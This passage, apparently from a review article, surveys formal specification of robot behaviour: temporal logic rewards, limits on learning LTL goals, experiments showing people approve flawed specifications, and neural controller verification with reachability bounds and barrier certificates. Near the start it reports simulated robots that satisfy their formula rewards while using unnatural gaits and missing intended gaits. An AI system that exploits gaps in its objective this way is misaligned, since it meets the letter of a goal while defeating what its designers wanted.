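In a follow-up paper, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had two language models write the formulas and took the thresholds from recordings of expert policies. When GPT-5.5 wrote formulas without prescribing a gait, the robot reached the commanded speed in every run. But no formula ruled out the rapid steps and pronounced bounce it used at 0.3 metres a second, which the researchers call "visibly unnatural and undesirable". When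 gaits were prescribed, the robot trained with Qwen 3.6's formulas got full marks for speed at all nine test speeds but missed the intended gait at five of them, even though its reward included the gait.

The follow-up also shows that a formula can be only loosely related to what a robot does. The researchers discarded a formula if the expert policies violated it more than half the time, so one that the experts violated in 45% of the recorded moments could still serve as a requirement. Longer windows, which let a formula describe more of the motion, often made training worse. With Qwen's gait formulas, the success rate fell from 100% with a one-step window to 27.8% with a 30-step window. One bad moment keeps the minimum low until it leaves the window, so the robot keeps losing reward for a mistake it has already corrected.

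All of this took place in simulation. In both papers, the researchers scored the robots on speed, survival, energy use and a visual check of the gait, but did not report the share of runs that satisfied the formulas.

### What no amount of training can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), better rewards and longer training cannot guarantee closing the remaining gap.

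Their example is an agent with two buttons. Each press of one button takes the agent to its goal with a small probability p, and each press of the other takes it to an inescapable trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and its formula is "F goal". Over an unlimited run, pressing only the right button reaches the goal with certainty, while pressing only the wrong one never does.

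The agent learns which is which only if it sees something happen in training, and the probability of that in N presses is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give a 1% chance of seeing the event. In the other 99% of cases the agent has to guess, and it will be wrong half the time. More training helps with this p, but p could be smaller. Atasever and colleagues trained their robot for 400 million steps, which would give at most a 33% chance of seeing an event with a probability of one in a billion. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For 90% confidence this is 1.6 million presses when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. Since p is unknown, there is no way to tell when the agent has trained enough. The goal "never enter the trap" has the same problem.

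The theorem shows that a guarantee is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Stay upright for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay upright", "eventually reach the dock" and GF recharge are not. For formulas that are not finitary, no algorithm can guarantee, after a number of samples fixed in advance, that its policy is probably close to the best possible in every environment with finitely many states and actions, even if it can try any action in any state.

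The result does not show that trained policies are usually bad. The agent with the two buttons may guess right, and in many environments the important events are common enough to turn up early in training. The result also does not rule out proofs about one finished network in one known environment, which is a different task. Engineers can calculate how much training is enough if they know the smallest probability of any possible event, but nobody knows that number for a robot on a building site.

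### Making the goal learnable by changing it

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the operators of LTL but discounts the future. With a discount factor λ slightly below 1, "eventually a" is worth λⁿ if a first becomes true at step n, and "always a" is worth 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n. The paper shows that an algorithm can learn near-optimal policies for such goals with a guarantee. If all the operators use the same λ, an automaton with rewards can express the goal exactly.

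Discounting weakens the goal. With λ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a robot that falls after ten seconds scores 0.993 out of 1 for "always stay upright". If p is one in a million, an agent that keeps pressing the trap button scores about 0.9999 on average for "never enter the trap", although it is certain to enter it eventually. Both buttons now count as near-optimal, which makes the guarantee possible.

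Discounting can also produce behaviour that people would not expect from the formula. "Always stay at the dock, and eventually leave it" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, so no run satisfies it. With discounting, by Alur and colleagues' analysis of a formula of this form, the best policy when λ is 0.99 is to stay for 69 steps, about 1.4 seconds, and then leave, which scores one half.

Another approach is to fix the length of the run. A logic for finite runs makes learning straightforward, but Alur and colleagues note that GF a and FG a then both mean only that a is true at the end. A robot that stays away from its charger all day and reaches it only at the last step would therefore satisfy a goal meant to make it recharge again and again.

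Adding time windows to a formula keeps more of the intended meaning. At 50 samples a second, the repaired docking formula can be judged true or false after about 1,750 steps, so it is finitary. The guarantee still covers only environments with finitely many states, which excludes a legged robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) used time windows for a simulated mobile robot with two moving charging stations. In each run of 300 steps, the robot had to visit one of the stations within every window of 90 steps. This rules out the last-minute visit, but a robot that followed a charger throughout the run would still comply. In a harder task, the robot also had to reach two randomly moving targets on time and stay with each for a set period. The robot satisfied the specification 95.2% of the time during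 learning, and most of the violations were missed deadlines.

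## Experiments on whether people can check a formally specified plan

A person who approves a temporal logic formula for a robot approves every trajectory the formula permits. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested whether people can judge such a set of trajectories for a small grid game. Participants made many mistakes, and training in formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems, helped only a little.

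### The capture-the-flag experiment

In the 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from formal methods research groups. The participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game and STL notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases picked at random from a set of 60.

Each case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team's movements. The blue team wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red agents, which appear on some maps and never move. Participants answered that the specification was valid because every plan that satisfies it wins, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because at least one plan that satisfies it loses. They also rated their confidence. They earned $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, and the best scorer could earn another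 $25.

Here is an invented specification for such a game, with distances in squares:

G[0,20](distance to red ≥ 2) and F[0,20](distance to flag = 0) and F[0,20](distance to home = 0)

An agent that fetches the flag and carries it home satisfies this formula and wins. An agent can also satisfy it by walking to the flag and staying there, which loses the game, because the agent starts at home and so meets the last clause at step 0. To require the return trip, the author would have to put the last clause inside the one before it: F[0,10](distance to flag = 0 and F[0,10](distance to home = 0)).

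Siu and colleagues showed each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. One possible reason is that a reader can understand every word of a specification without noticing a gap in it. The English version of the invented specification, "at some time be at the flag, and at some time be at home", has the same gap as the formula.

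Picking among the three answers at random would have scored about 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, which is better than the participants did.

### Approving rules that allow a loss

Participants tended to approve specifications even when they were invalid, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. They were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large, at 0.82 and −1.12 standard deviations.

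They suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows only that the specification allows a win. In the earlier example of the 252 grid paths and the bucket in the corner, any of 251 paths would have reassured someone who checked this way. Participants who were unsure may also have chosen "valid" by default, or assumed that whoever wrote the rules had written them properly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but they call for different remedies, such as helping people find bad plans if they stop searching too early, or giving them a reason to doubt the rules if they trust whoever wrote them.

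The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences outside a game. Rejecting a sound specification makes an engineer spend time looking for a nonexistent fault, while approving a flawed one means the robot may do something the specification should have ruled out.

### Trained people were as confident when wrong

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.28, so familiarity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in participants' ranks. Scores varied considerably even among the 13 people who rated themselves familiar. Siu and colleagues had lowered some of the self-ratings after reading participants' explanations, because some participants thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic.

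The familiar group reported very high confidence, which did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This may be the more worrying result for a manager who relies on an expert's approval, because the experts' confidence in this experiment would not have helped the manager decide which specifications to send for a second opinion. The other 49 participants were more confident in their right answers, but only by 0.12 standard deviations.

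Thirteen people are too few to represent experts in general. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods specialists seldom check specifications by hand, and usually write them or use software that works with them. Someone trained to write rules may have little practice in finding cases where they fail.

### Asking people to show their work

A natural remedy is to make people explore what a specification permits before they judge it. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults, using a similar game in which a blue agent must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

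One group answered without drawing anything. The other two first had to draw trajectories on the map. They needed three that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid", since a single losing trajectory proves that answer. In one of the two drawing groups, software checked each trajectory against the specification and rejected those that broke it. A participant who failed three times in a row could give up on the question, and the researchers marked it wrong.

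These results are from the proceedings version of the paper. The accuracy and time figures exclude people who gave up on the entire task.

| Group | People | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

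Four more participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed them separately. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

The paper's test of those differences contains a misprint. Both the preprint and the proceedings report an F statistic of 0.0804 with a p-value of 0.453, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.92. An F of 0.804 would give 0.454, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The test's degrees of freedom also imply 45 people, while the table leaves 43. The conclusion is the same with either F, since both p-values are far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

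The groups were too small to rule out a benefit from drawing trajectories. Based on the figures in the table, the feedback group's 5-point advantage over the answer-only group has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +16 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain of 10 points. However, doubling the time people spent on the task did not make them reliable within a single session.

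The drawings help explain why. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Permitted trajectories tended to accompany correct answers when the specification was valid, but wrong answers when it was invalid. Given an invalid specification, a participant could draw three permitted wins, answer "valid" and miss the permitted loss. Others seem to have answered "invalid" correctly but for the wrong reason, because they relied on a losing trajectory that the specification forbade.

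One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged". If the imagined robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still run out of time. This method looks for ways to lose first, so finding winning trajectories can't end the search early. The instructions called for three wins before a "valid" answer, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that drawing examples may have focused people on only some of the possibilities.

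### Why 45% and 65% cannot be compared

We can't tell what caused the 20-point gap between the two average accuracies, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Better teaching may not be the reason, since even the 2024 group that drew nothing scored 62%.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
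| Symbols in a specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Presentation | Formula, text or tree | Formula with its operators in words |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of possible answers matters most. In 2023, participants who saw that a specification was faulty but chose the wrong one of the two "invalid" answers got no credit, while in 2024 they would have got full marks. The averages look much more alike when compared with random guessing, at 12 and 15 points above chance. This adjustment is rough, because people who are unsure don't choose evenly among the answers.

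The 2024 participants also had video tutorials and a different game, and the researchers excluded participants who gave up. Longer specifications should have made the later task harder, though neither experiment found a significant effect of length.

The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in 2024 either, as whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. Having to produce a losing trajectory may have changed how people answered, or the smaller experiment may have missed the effect. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the 2023 data, with some support from older studies.

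### Misreading the logic itself

Many people misunderstand the symbols, though a person can fail at these games even without doing so. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies the errors people make with LTL. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

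The study had four rounds over two years. Ninety students in a logic course wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to find common errors. They then tested the best questions on 57 students from the next year's course and on 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Finally, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate slips from misconceptions.

The students in the second round got 23% of the answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups did worse at writing formulas from English sentences, where the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. These writing errors matter because an engineer has to write a specification before anyone can read it.

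The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, G. For example, someone who wants a robot to stop whenever a person is near might write "person near → stop". Without G in front, this formula applies only to the first moment of the run, so the robot need not stop for anyone who arrives later.

Participants misread "until" in two ways. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, treated *a* U *b* as if it could be true even if *b* never happened. Others thought that *a* has to stop when *b* begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second misreading with the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula "on U destination" allows it to run forever.

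Another exercise asked for a formula stating that a red light is on in exactly one state. Slides for *Little Tricky Logic* show a wrong answer that looks reasonable:

F red and G(red → G not red)

"Always" includes the present moment, so the second clause requires the light to be off at the moment it is on, and no run can satisfy the formula. The correct version, F red and G(red → X G not red), adds a "next" so that the light has to be off from the following step onwards.

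Greenman and colleagues make a slip of this kind themselves when they call "G(red) U (not red)", a formula some students wrote, unsatisfiable. By the standard definition of U, a run that starts with the red light off satisfies it.

### Judging one trajectory and judging all of them

Greenman and colleagues also gave people a formula and one trajectory and asked whether the trajectory satisfied it. They classed 82 of 728 such judgements, or 11%, as showing a misconception. A follow-up paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compares the tasks more directly. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed students and researchers, with some questions on a version of LTL for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

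| Group | Judge one trajectory | Put a formula into English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a specialist course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people at or near a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners before any lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

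The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows can't be used to rank them. In every row, though, judging one trajectory was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest.

These low error rates can be consistent with the Lincoln Laboratory results because the tasks are different. A person can judge one trajectory by marking, step by step, where each part of the formula is true. In Greenman and colleagues' first study, a trajectory had only five states, the last of which repeated forever. Judging a specification requires considering every trajectory it permits, without being told which one matters. If an agent can move in four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 4³⁰ possible sequences of moves, about a billion billion, before walls and rules remove any. A person can't check them one by one, so they have to reason about the whole set or look for an exception.

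Someone who reads every symbol correctly can therefore still approve a bad specification. Misreading the notation but still judging the specification correctly is less likely, since a person who misunderstands "until" will look for exceptions among the wrong cases. Teaching the notation better helps, but addresses only part of the problem.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the single-trajectory answers from the 2022 study and found a similar lean towards approval. Participants were generally accurate, but they had more trouble when the trajectory did not satisfy the formula. In one round, right answers about such trajectories did not significantly outnumber wrong ones, although they did in every other comparison.

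### Whether "formal" means "interpretable"

Many researchers present temporal logic as a way to make robots understandable, and their reasoning is partly sound. Each symbol in a formula has an exact meaning, a short formula fits on one line, and anyone who knows the notation can translate it into English. The 260,000 weights in a walking policy have none of these properties.

Siu and colleagues examined the evidence for claims that formal specifications are interpretable to people. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 made this claim. Three of these cited social science research in support of their method, but none built that research into the algorithm. None of the 25 tested the claim on people other than the authors.

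The audit covers one database and one search phrase, and an untested claim can still be true. But the audit shows that these researchers relied on intuition, so the two experiments matter more than their size suggests.

Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability. A temporal logic formula can be exact while its consequences are hard to see. The rules of chess are likewise exact, and a child can learn to tell a legal move from an illegal one, but nobody can foresee all the possible games by reading the rules.

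In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what counted as winning, so a computer could have checked whether every permitted plan wins. A defender of formal methods could therefore object that people were never supposed to do this by hand. Hurley and colleagues accept that their task can be framed as verification, but they needed a goal they could write down to mark the answers. They argue that people who can't validate a specification against such a simple aim will probably do worse with one like "watch out for nearby cyclists".

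When somebody has written a requirement down, software should check the plan against it. Software can't check a requirement that nobody wrote, such as leaving the cat's water bowl where it is. It is also uncertain whether harder aims must lead to worse results. A nurse may spot a dangerous hospital route faster than an abstract losing path, because she knows the corridor. But Siu and colleagues describe older research in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things, and made logical errors as a result.

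The disagreement is partly about which ability "interpretable" refers to. The evidence supports the claim that trained people can usually tell whether a given run satisfies a short formula, but not the stronger claim that people can read a specification and know what a robot will be free to do. Siu does not want to abandon formal specifications as explanations. He told MIT News that researchers need to put much more work into how they present them and how people use them.

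### From the grid to a working robot

Siu and colleagues rightly decline to apply their accuracy figures to real robots, because a 45% score on a grid does not mean that engineers approve faulty specifications 55% of the time.

Some differences suggest that checking plans for real systems is harder. The red agents stood still, unlike people and forklifts. The 2023 specifications were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News was much shorter than anything in a real system. Length had no significant effect in the experiments, but they covered only ranges of 17 to 49 and 43 to 97 symbols, which is weak evidence about a document with thousands. Accuracy in 2023 also tended to fall slightly as complexity rose.

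Other differences favour the professional. A safety engineer may have weeks instead of a few minutes, as well as colleagues who look for mistakes and software that lists counterexamples. Most participants had learned the notation that day. Hurley and colleagues also deliberately made their specifications harder by using grid coordinates. A working engineer could instead write a rule such as "always stay more than 2 squares from red", which would have made the task trivial. Participants lost at most a small payment for a wrong answer, while an engineer could lose a job or injure someone.

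More time and higher stakes do not remove the bias towards approval, and experience could make it worse. Suppose that 95 of every 100 specifications a checker sees are sound. A checker who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five faulty ones. Years of uneventful approvals would also give the checker reason to feel confident. To find out how good its checkers are, an organisation should therefore measure how many faulty specifications they catch, for instance by slipping in some with known faults.

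The results are most worrying for situations like the experiments, where a customer or site manager with brief training reads a robot's rules and approves them. Hurley and colleagues recruited participants with such users in mind, because makers of household and farm robots hope that owners will reprogram their robots. Without tools, these owners would face the same kind of task as the participants, but with longer rules and no one to check their answers.

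### Letting software choose the examples

If people are better at judging one trajectory than a whole set, software can have them judge a series of single trajectories instead. Prasad and colleagues describe a tool called PICK that does this. A language model turns an English requirement into several candidate formulas, and the tool adds variants based on known misconceptions. It then finds a trajectory that satisfies one of two candidates but not the other. The person decides whether that trajectory is acceptable, and the answer counts against one of the two.

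For a robot that has to return to its dock, the candidate formulas might be "F dock" and "FG dock". The tool could show the owner a run in which the robot touches the dock and then leaves. An owner who rejects this run has chosen "FG dock" without reading either formula. If the owner's answers eliminate every candidate, the tool reports a problem instead of offering the least bad formula.

In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified trajectories for sets of three to nine candidate formulas, taken from answers collected in the misconception research. The median number of classifications ranged from 8 to 13, so the task is manageable. However, these figures measure only effort, not whether people ended up with the right formula.

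The tool's questions cover only differences between its candidates. If every candidate leaves out the cat's water bowl, none of the questions will be about it, and the owner will notice the omission only if it shows up in one of the trajectories. The tool is therefore better suited to choosing among interpretations of a stated requirement than to finding a missing requirement.

Hurley and colleagues propose a related aid for people who already have a specification. Software could use robustness scores to find varied runs that barely satisfy the formula, and show them to the checker. In the docking example, the robot might stop 20 centimetres short in one of these runs. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because this gives them less opportunity to simply approve. Their experiments did not test either idea.

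People could also be trained to read formal specifications. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes. The tutor could reduce errors with "until" and missing "always" operators, but reading the operators is a different skill from searching for a losing plan.

Language models can also write the formula, so people don't have to do the task they find hardest. Tumova and colleagues note that this approach has become popular and that some researchers now seek guarantees that the translation is correct. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) both use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets its confidence threshold using examples with known answers. In general, this method can guarantee a chosen success rate, say 95%, on average over new cases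 that resemble the examples. At that rate, one translation in 20 could still be wrong, and the guarantee may not cover an owner's unusual request.

A faithful translation also omits whatever the speaker left out. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes LIMP, a system that translates instructions into LTL and uses the resulting formula to plan a robot's behaviour. Its guarantee of correctness depends on the translated formula, on how the system matches words to objects, and on its model of the robot's actions. Somebody has to inspect the translation and the map of objects to find out whether the formula expresses what the user wanted. That person must again decide whether everything the formula permits is acceptable.

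## Proving that a neural controller meets a goal

Once people have settled on a formula for the goal, they can use verification software to try to prove that every trajectory a finished controller can produce satisfies it. By 2026, researchers had such proofs for small networks that fly simulated drones or steer wheeled robots for several seconds. Learned walking controllers are much larger, and walking robots repeatedly make and break contact with the ground, which these methods handle badly.

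### Following a set of states

Nobody knows a robot's exact state, so the calculation starts from a set X₀ that contains every state the robot might be in. This is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The tool bounds the network's outputs over the whole box, then combines the box and these bounds with a model f of the physics. The result is a new box that contains every possible next state:

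Xₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Xₖ, w in W }

Here W is the set of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that the proof allows for. The tool repeats the calculation for each control step. If no box touches an unsafe state and the last box lies inside the goal, every trajectory of the model is safe at each step and reaches the goal. A site manager can also use the boxes as a forecast, because each one shows where the robot could be at a given step.

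Suppose a cleaning robot drives towards a staircase and should stop half a metre from the edge. Its distance from the edge is x metres, and its neural network has a single unit, a ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Every half second, the network sets the speed to u = relu(x − 0.5) metres a second, so the distance at the next update is x − 0.5u. The robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from the edge.

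Over this range, the network's output lies between 0.5 and 0.7. With plain interval arithmetic, the tool pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed, which gives 1.0 − 0.35 = 0.65 metres. It also pairs the longest distance with the lowest speed, which gives 0.95 metres. The table continues the calculation.

| Step | Distances the robot can really have | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 to 1.200 m | 1.000 to 1.200 m |
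| 1 | 0.750 to 0.850 m | 0.650 to 0.950 m |
| 2 | 0.625 to 0.675 m | 0.425 to 0.875 m |
| 3 | 0.563 to 0.588 m | 0.238 to 0.875 m |
| 4 | 0.531 to 0.544 m | 0.050 to 0.875 m |
| 5 | 0.516 to 0.522 m | −0.138 to 0.875 m |

The real robot slows down and never comes closer than half a metre to the edge of the stairs. The bounds always contain the real distances, but by the fifth step they also include positions beyond the edge, so the tool can't prove that the robot is safe, although it is. Engineers call such a method sound because it never certifies a robot that is unsafe in its model, and incomplete because it may fail to certify a safe one.

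### Why the bounds grow loose

The interval calculation went wrong because it left out how speed depends on distance. It included the case of a robot 1.0 metre from the edge driving at 0.7 metres a second, but the controller commands that speed only at 1.2 metres.

A smaller example shows the problem. For any x between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(x) is zero. Interval arithmetic gives each relu(x) the range 0 to 1 and treats the two as unrelated, so it computes a minimum difference of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1.

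Many tools now use a method called CROWN, which bounds a network's output with straight-line functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. For the staircase robot, relu(x − 0.5) equals x − 0.5 as long as x is at least 0.5. The next distance is then 0.5x + 0.25, and the tool gets the exact ranges in the table's middle column. The bounds become loose again when a unit's input could be positive or negative, because no single line fits both cases. For example, if the input z lies between −1 and 1, the tool can bound relu(z) below by 0 and above by (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the upper bound is 0.5, but the true value is 0. Every such unit adds some slack, which carries over to the next control step.

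In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) measured how the slack accumulates for a quadcopter with a neural controller. Over their standard time span, the computed sets typically had 1.9 times the volume of the region that simulated flights reached. Over a span five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42% of flights for which the computed set grew to infinite size.

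Cutting the starting box into pieces and analysing each piece separately tightens the bounds. With eight pieces, Shen and Chou reduced the infinite cases to 24% and the ratio to 6.2. But the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. Halving every side of a 12-dimensional box gives 4,096 pieces, and doing the same to a 36-dimensional one gives about 69 billion. Tools therefore have to choose which sides to cut.

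Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) computed the boxes during training and penalised large ones. They trained two networks to steer a simulated wheeled vehicle, one with a heavy penalty on box size and one with a light penalty. The two vehicles moved almost identically, so watching them would have given an observer no reason to trust one more than the other. But the heavily penalised network had much smaller boxes, so a fast tool could prove much more about it.

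### Certificates that cover unlimited time

The boxes cover a fixed number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state whose conditions involve only a single step, so a proof based on a certificate can hold for unlimited time. Below, F(x) = f(x, π(x)) is the next state under the controller.

A barrier function B proves that the robot stays in a safe set. It has to satisfy three conditions:

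- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(F(x)) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0

In words, the robot starts on the safe side of a line, everything dangerous is on the other side, and no single step crosses the line. B(x) = 0.5 − x works for the staircase robot if the owner counts any distance under half a metre as unsafe. When x is at least 0.5, the next distance, 0.5x + 0.25, is also at least 0.5. This proves that a robot that starts on the safe side stays there at every later step. Interval arithmetic could not prove this for two steps.

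A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the robot settles at a target state x*. V is continuous, and within some bounded region that the robot does not leave, it satisfies

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(F(x)) ≤ c × V(x), for some fixed c below 1

V acts like a height above the bottom of a bowl, and every step takes the robot a fixed fraction of the remaining way down. Weaker versions require only that V keeps falling. For the staircase robot, V(x) = x − 0.5 works at distances of at least half a metre, with c = 0.5. If the robot starts 1.2 metres from the edge, V falls from 0.7 to 0.0875 in three steps, so the robot is within 9 centimetres of its stopping point after 1.5 seconds.

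In temporal logic, the barrier function proves "always safe" and the Lyapunov function proves "eventually always near the target". A barrier function alone could certify the vacuum cleaner that never leaves its dock. Manganaris and colleagues note that certificates are mostly limited to these two kinds of goal. However, certificates work on larger systems than methods that handle richer formulas. A related certificate, the contraction metric, proves that a robot converges to a moving reference path instead of a fixed point.

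For a complicated robot, B and V are hard to guess from the equations, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues note that the result may be invalid because the network is too simple to represent any valid certificate, or because training enforced the conditions only at the sampled states. One remedy is to alternate between training the network and running a solver that searches for a state where a condition fails. Researchers add each state the solver finds to the training data, and the certificate is proved only when the solver shows that no such state exists.

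Skipping this check can lead to unsafe behavior. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tried a learned barrier function as a live safety filter on a simulated wheeled vehicle, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

Reachability can also give a result that holds for unlimited time. In another of Chaudhury and colleagues' vehicle tests, the box for step 23 fitted inside the box for step 22. Any state in the earlier box leads back into it, so the vehicle can never leave. The box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal region was a square with sides of 1 unit, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal forever but not that it stays in the goal region.

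### Two theoretical limits

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input in a given range can produce an output in a forbidden range. Chaudhury and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this problem is NP-complete. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 96 of them has up to 2⁹⁶ on-off patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸. No known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The NP-completeness result covers a single pass through the network and doesn't include any physics.

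Reachability is harder still for general hybrid systems, which switch between different equations of motion. It is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine correctly and in finite time, for every such system and target state, whether the system can reach that state. Researchers proved this in the 1990s by constructing hybrid systems that simulate computer programs. A continuous quantity can store the whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, so that halving it adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one, while the switches between equations carry out the program's instructions. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

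Both results are about methods that must work for every case, but an engineer needs a proof for only one controller. The safety proof for the staircase robot, which has a ReLU and two modes (driving and standing still), takes one line. The undecidability proof also assumes unlimited time and perfect precision. To store the number 100, the quantity would have to be exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far below the noise in any sensor.

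An engineer can also use loose bounds instead of exact calculations. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a drone controller with 96 ReLUs, in hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24. They didn't have to check all 8 × 10²⁸ on/off patterns of the ReLUs to prove that the simulated drone reaches its goal and avoids two obstacles, because the boxes stayed clear of the obstacles even with loose bounds. However, a tool that uses loose bounds may return no answer.

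### What researchers have proved

Published results are of two easily confused kinds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes checks on a trained network alone from checks on a control system, where the specification concerns the states of the robot or machine. A check on the network can show that it will never command more than a certain speed. A proof that the robot will not hit a wall must also include the physics and repeat the calculation over many steps.

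A yearly competition tests tools that verify single networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes results on 50 problems based on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 50, proving 34 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 16. The weakest of the five tools solved 19.

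The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Two other tools found counterexamples in 17 of the 50 problems, so at least one property must be counted as both proved and refuted, although no tool received a penalty. A borderline case that depends on rounding would explain this, and would also show that a computer proof depends on the arithmetic inside the tool.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, used a verification tool to check a wheeled robot's neural network. They limited the hidden layers to a width of 26 so that the tool could handle the network. For a given state, the tool bounded the speed and turning commands that the network could issue if each input was off by up to 0.01. This took 2.5 seconds per state on average. The researchers then simulated one control interval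 for each of nine combinations of commands within the bounds. They state that their method proves only the bounds on the commands, because the collision check relies on samples.

On the physical robot, 99.2% of the states along its paths passed this combined check, compared with 99.1% in simulation. Yet collisions rose from 1.7% of runs in simulation to 8.0% of 500 real trials. A high pass rate on a one-step check is evidently a poor guide to how often whole runs end in a collision.

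Proofs about the whole loop have their own competition, ARCH-COMP, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). The benchmarks are small compared with walking robots. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a new tool, CLIPPER, and tests it on the 2025 set, which has 12 tasks for nine systems. CLIPPER solved two tasks that a leading rival, CORA, did not. These involved an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with 6, which are among the largest systems in the set. The tests treated time as a series of separate steps, so a proof does not necessarily cover what happens between steps.

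The table gives the size of four calculations from recent papers, all run on the same model of graphics card.

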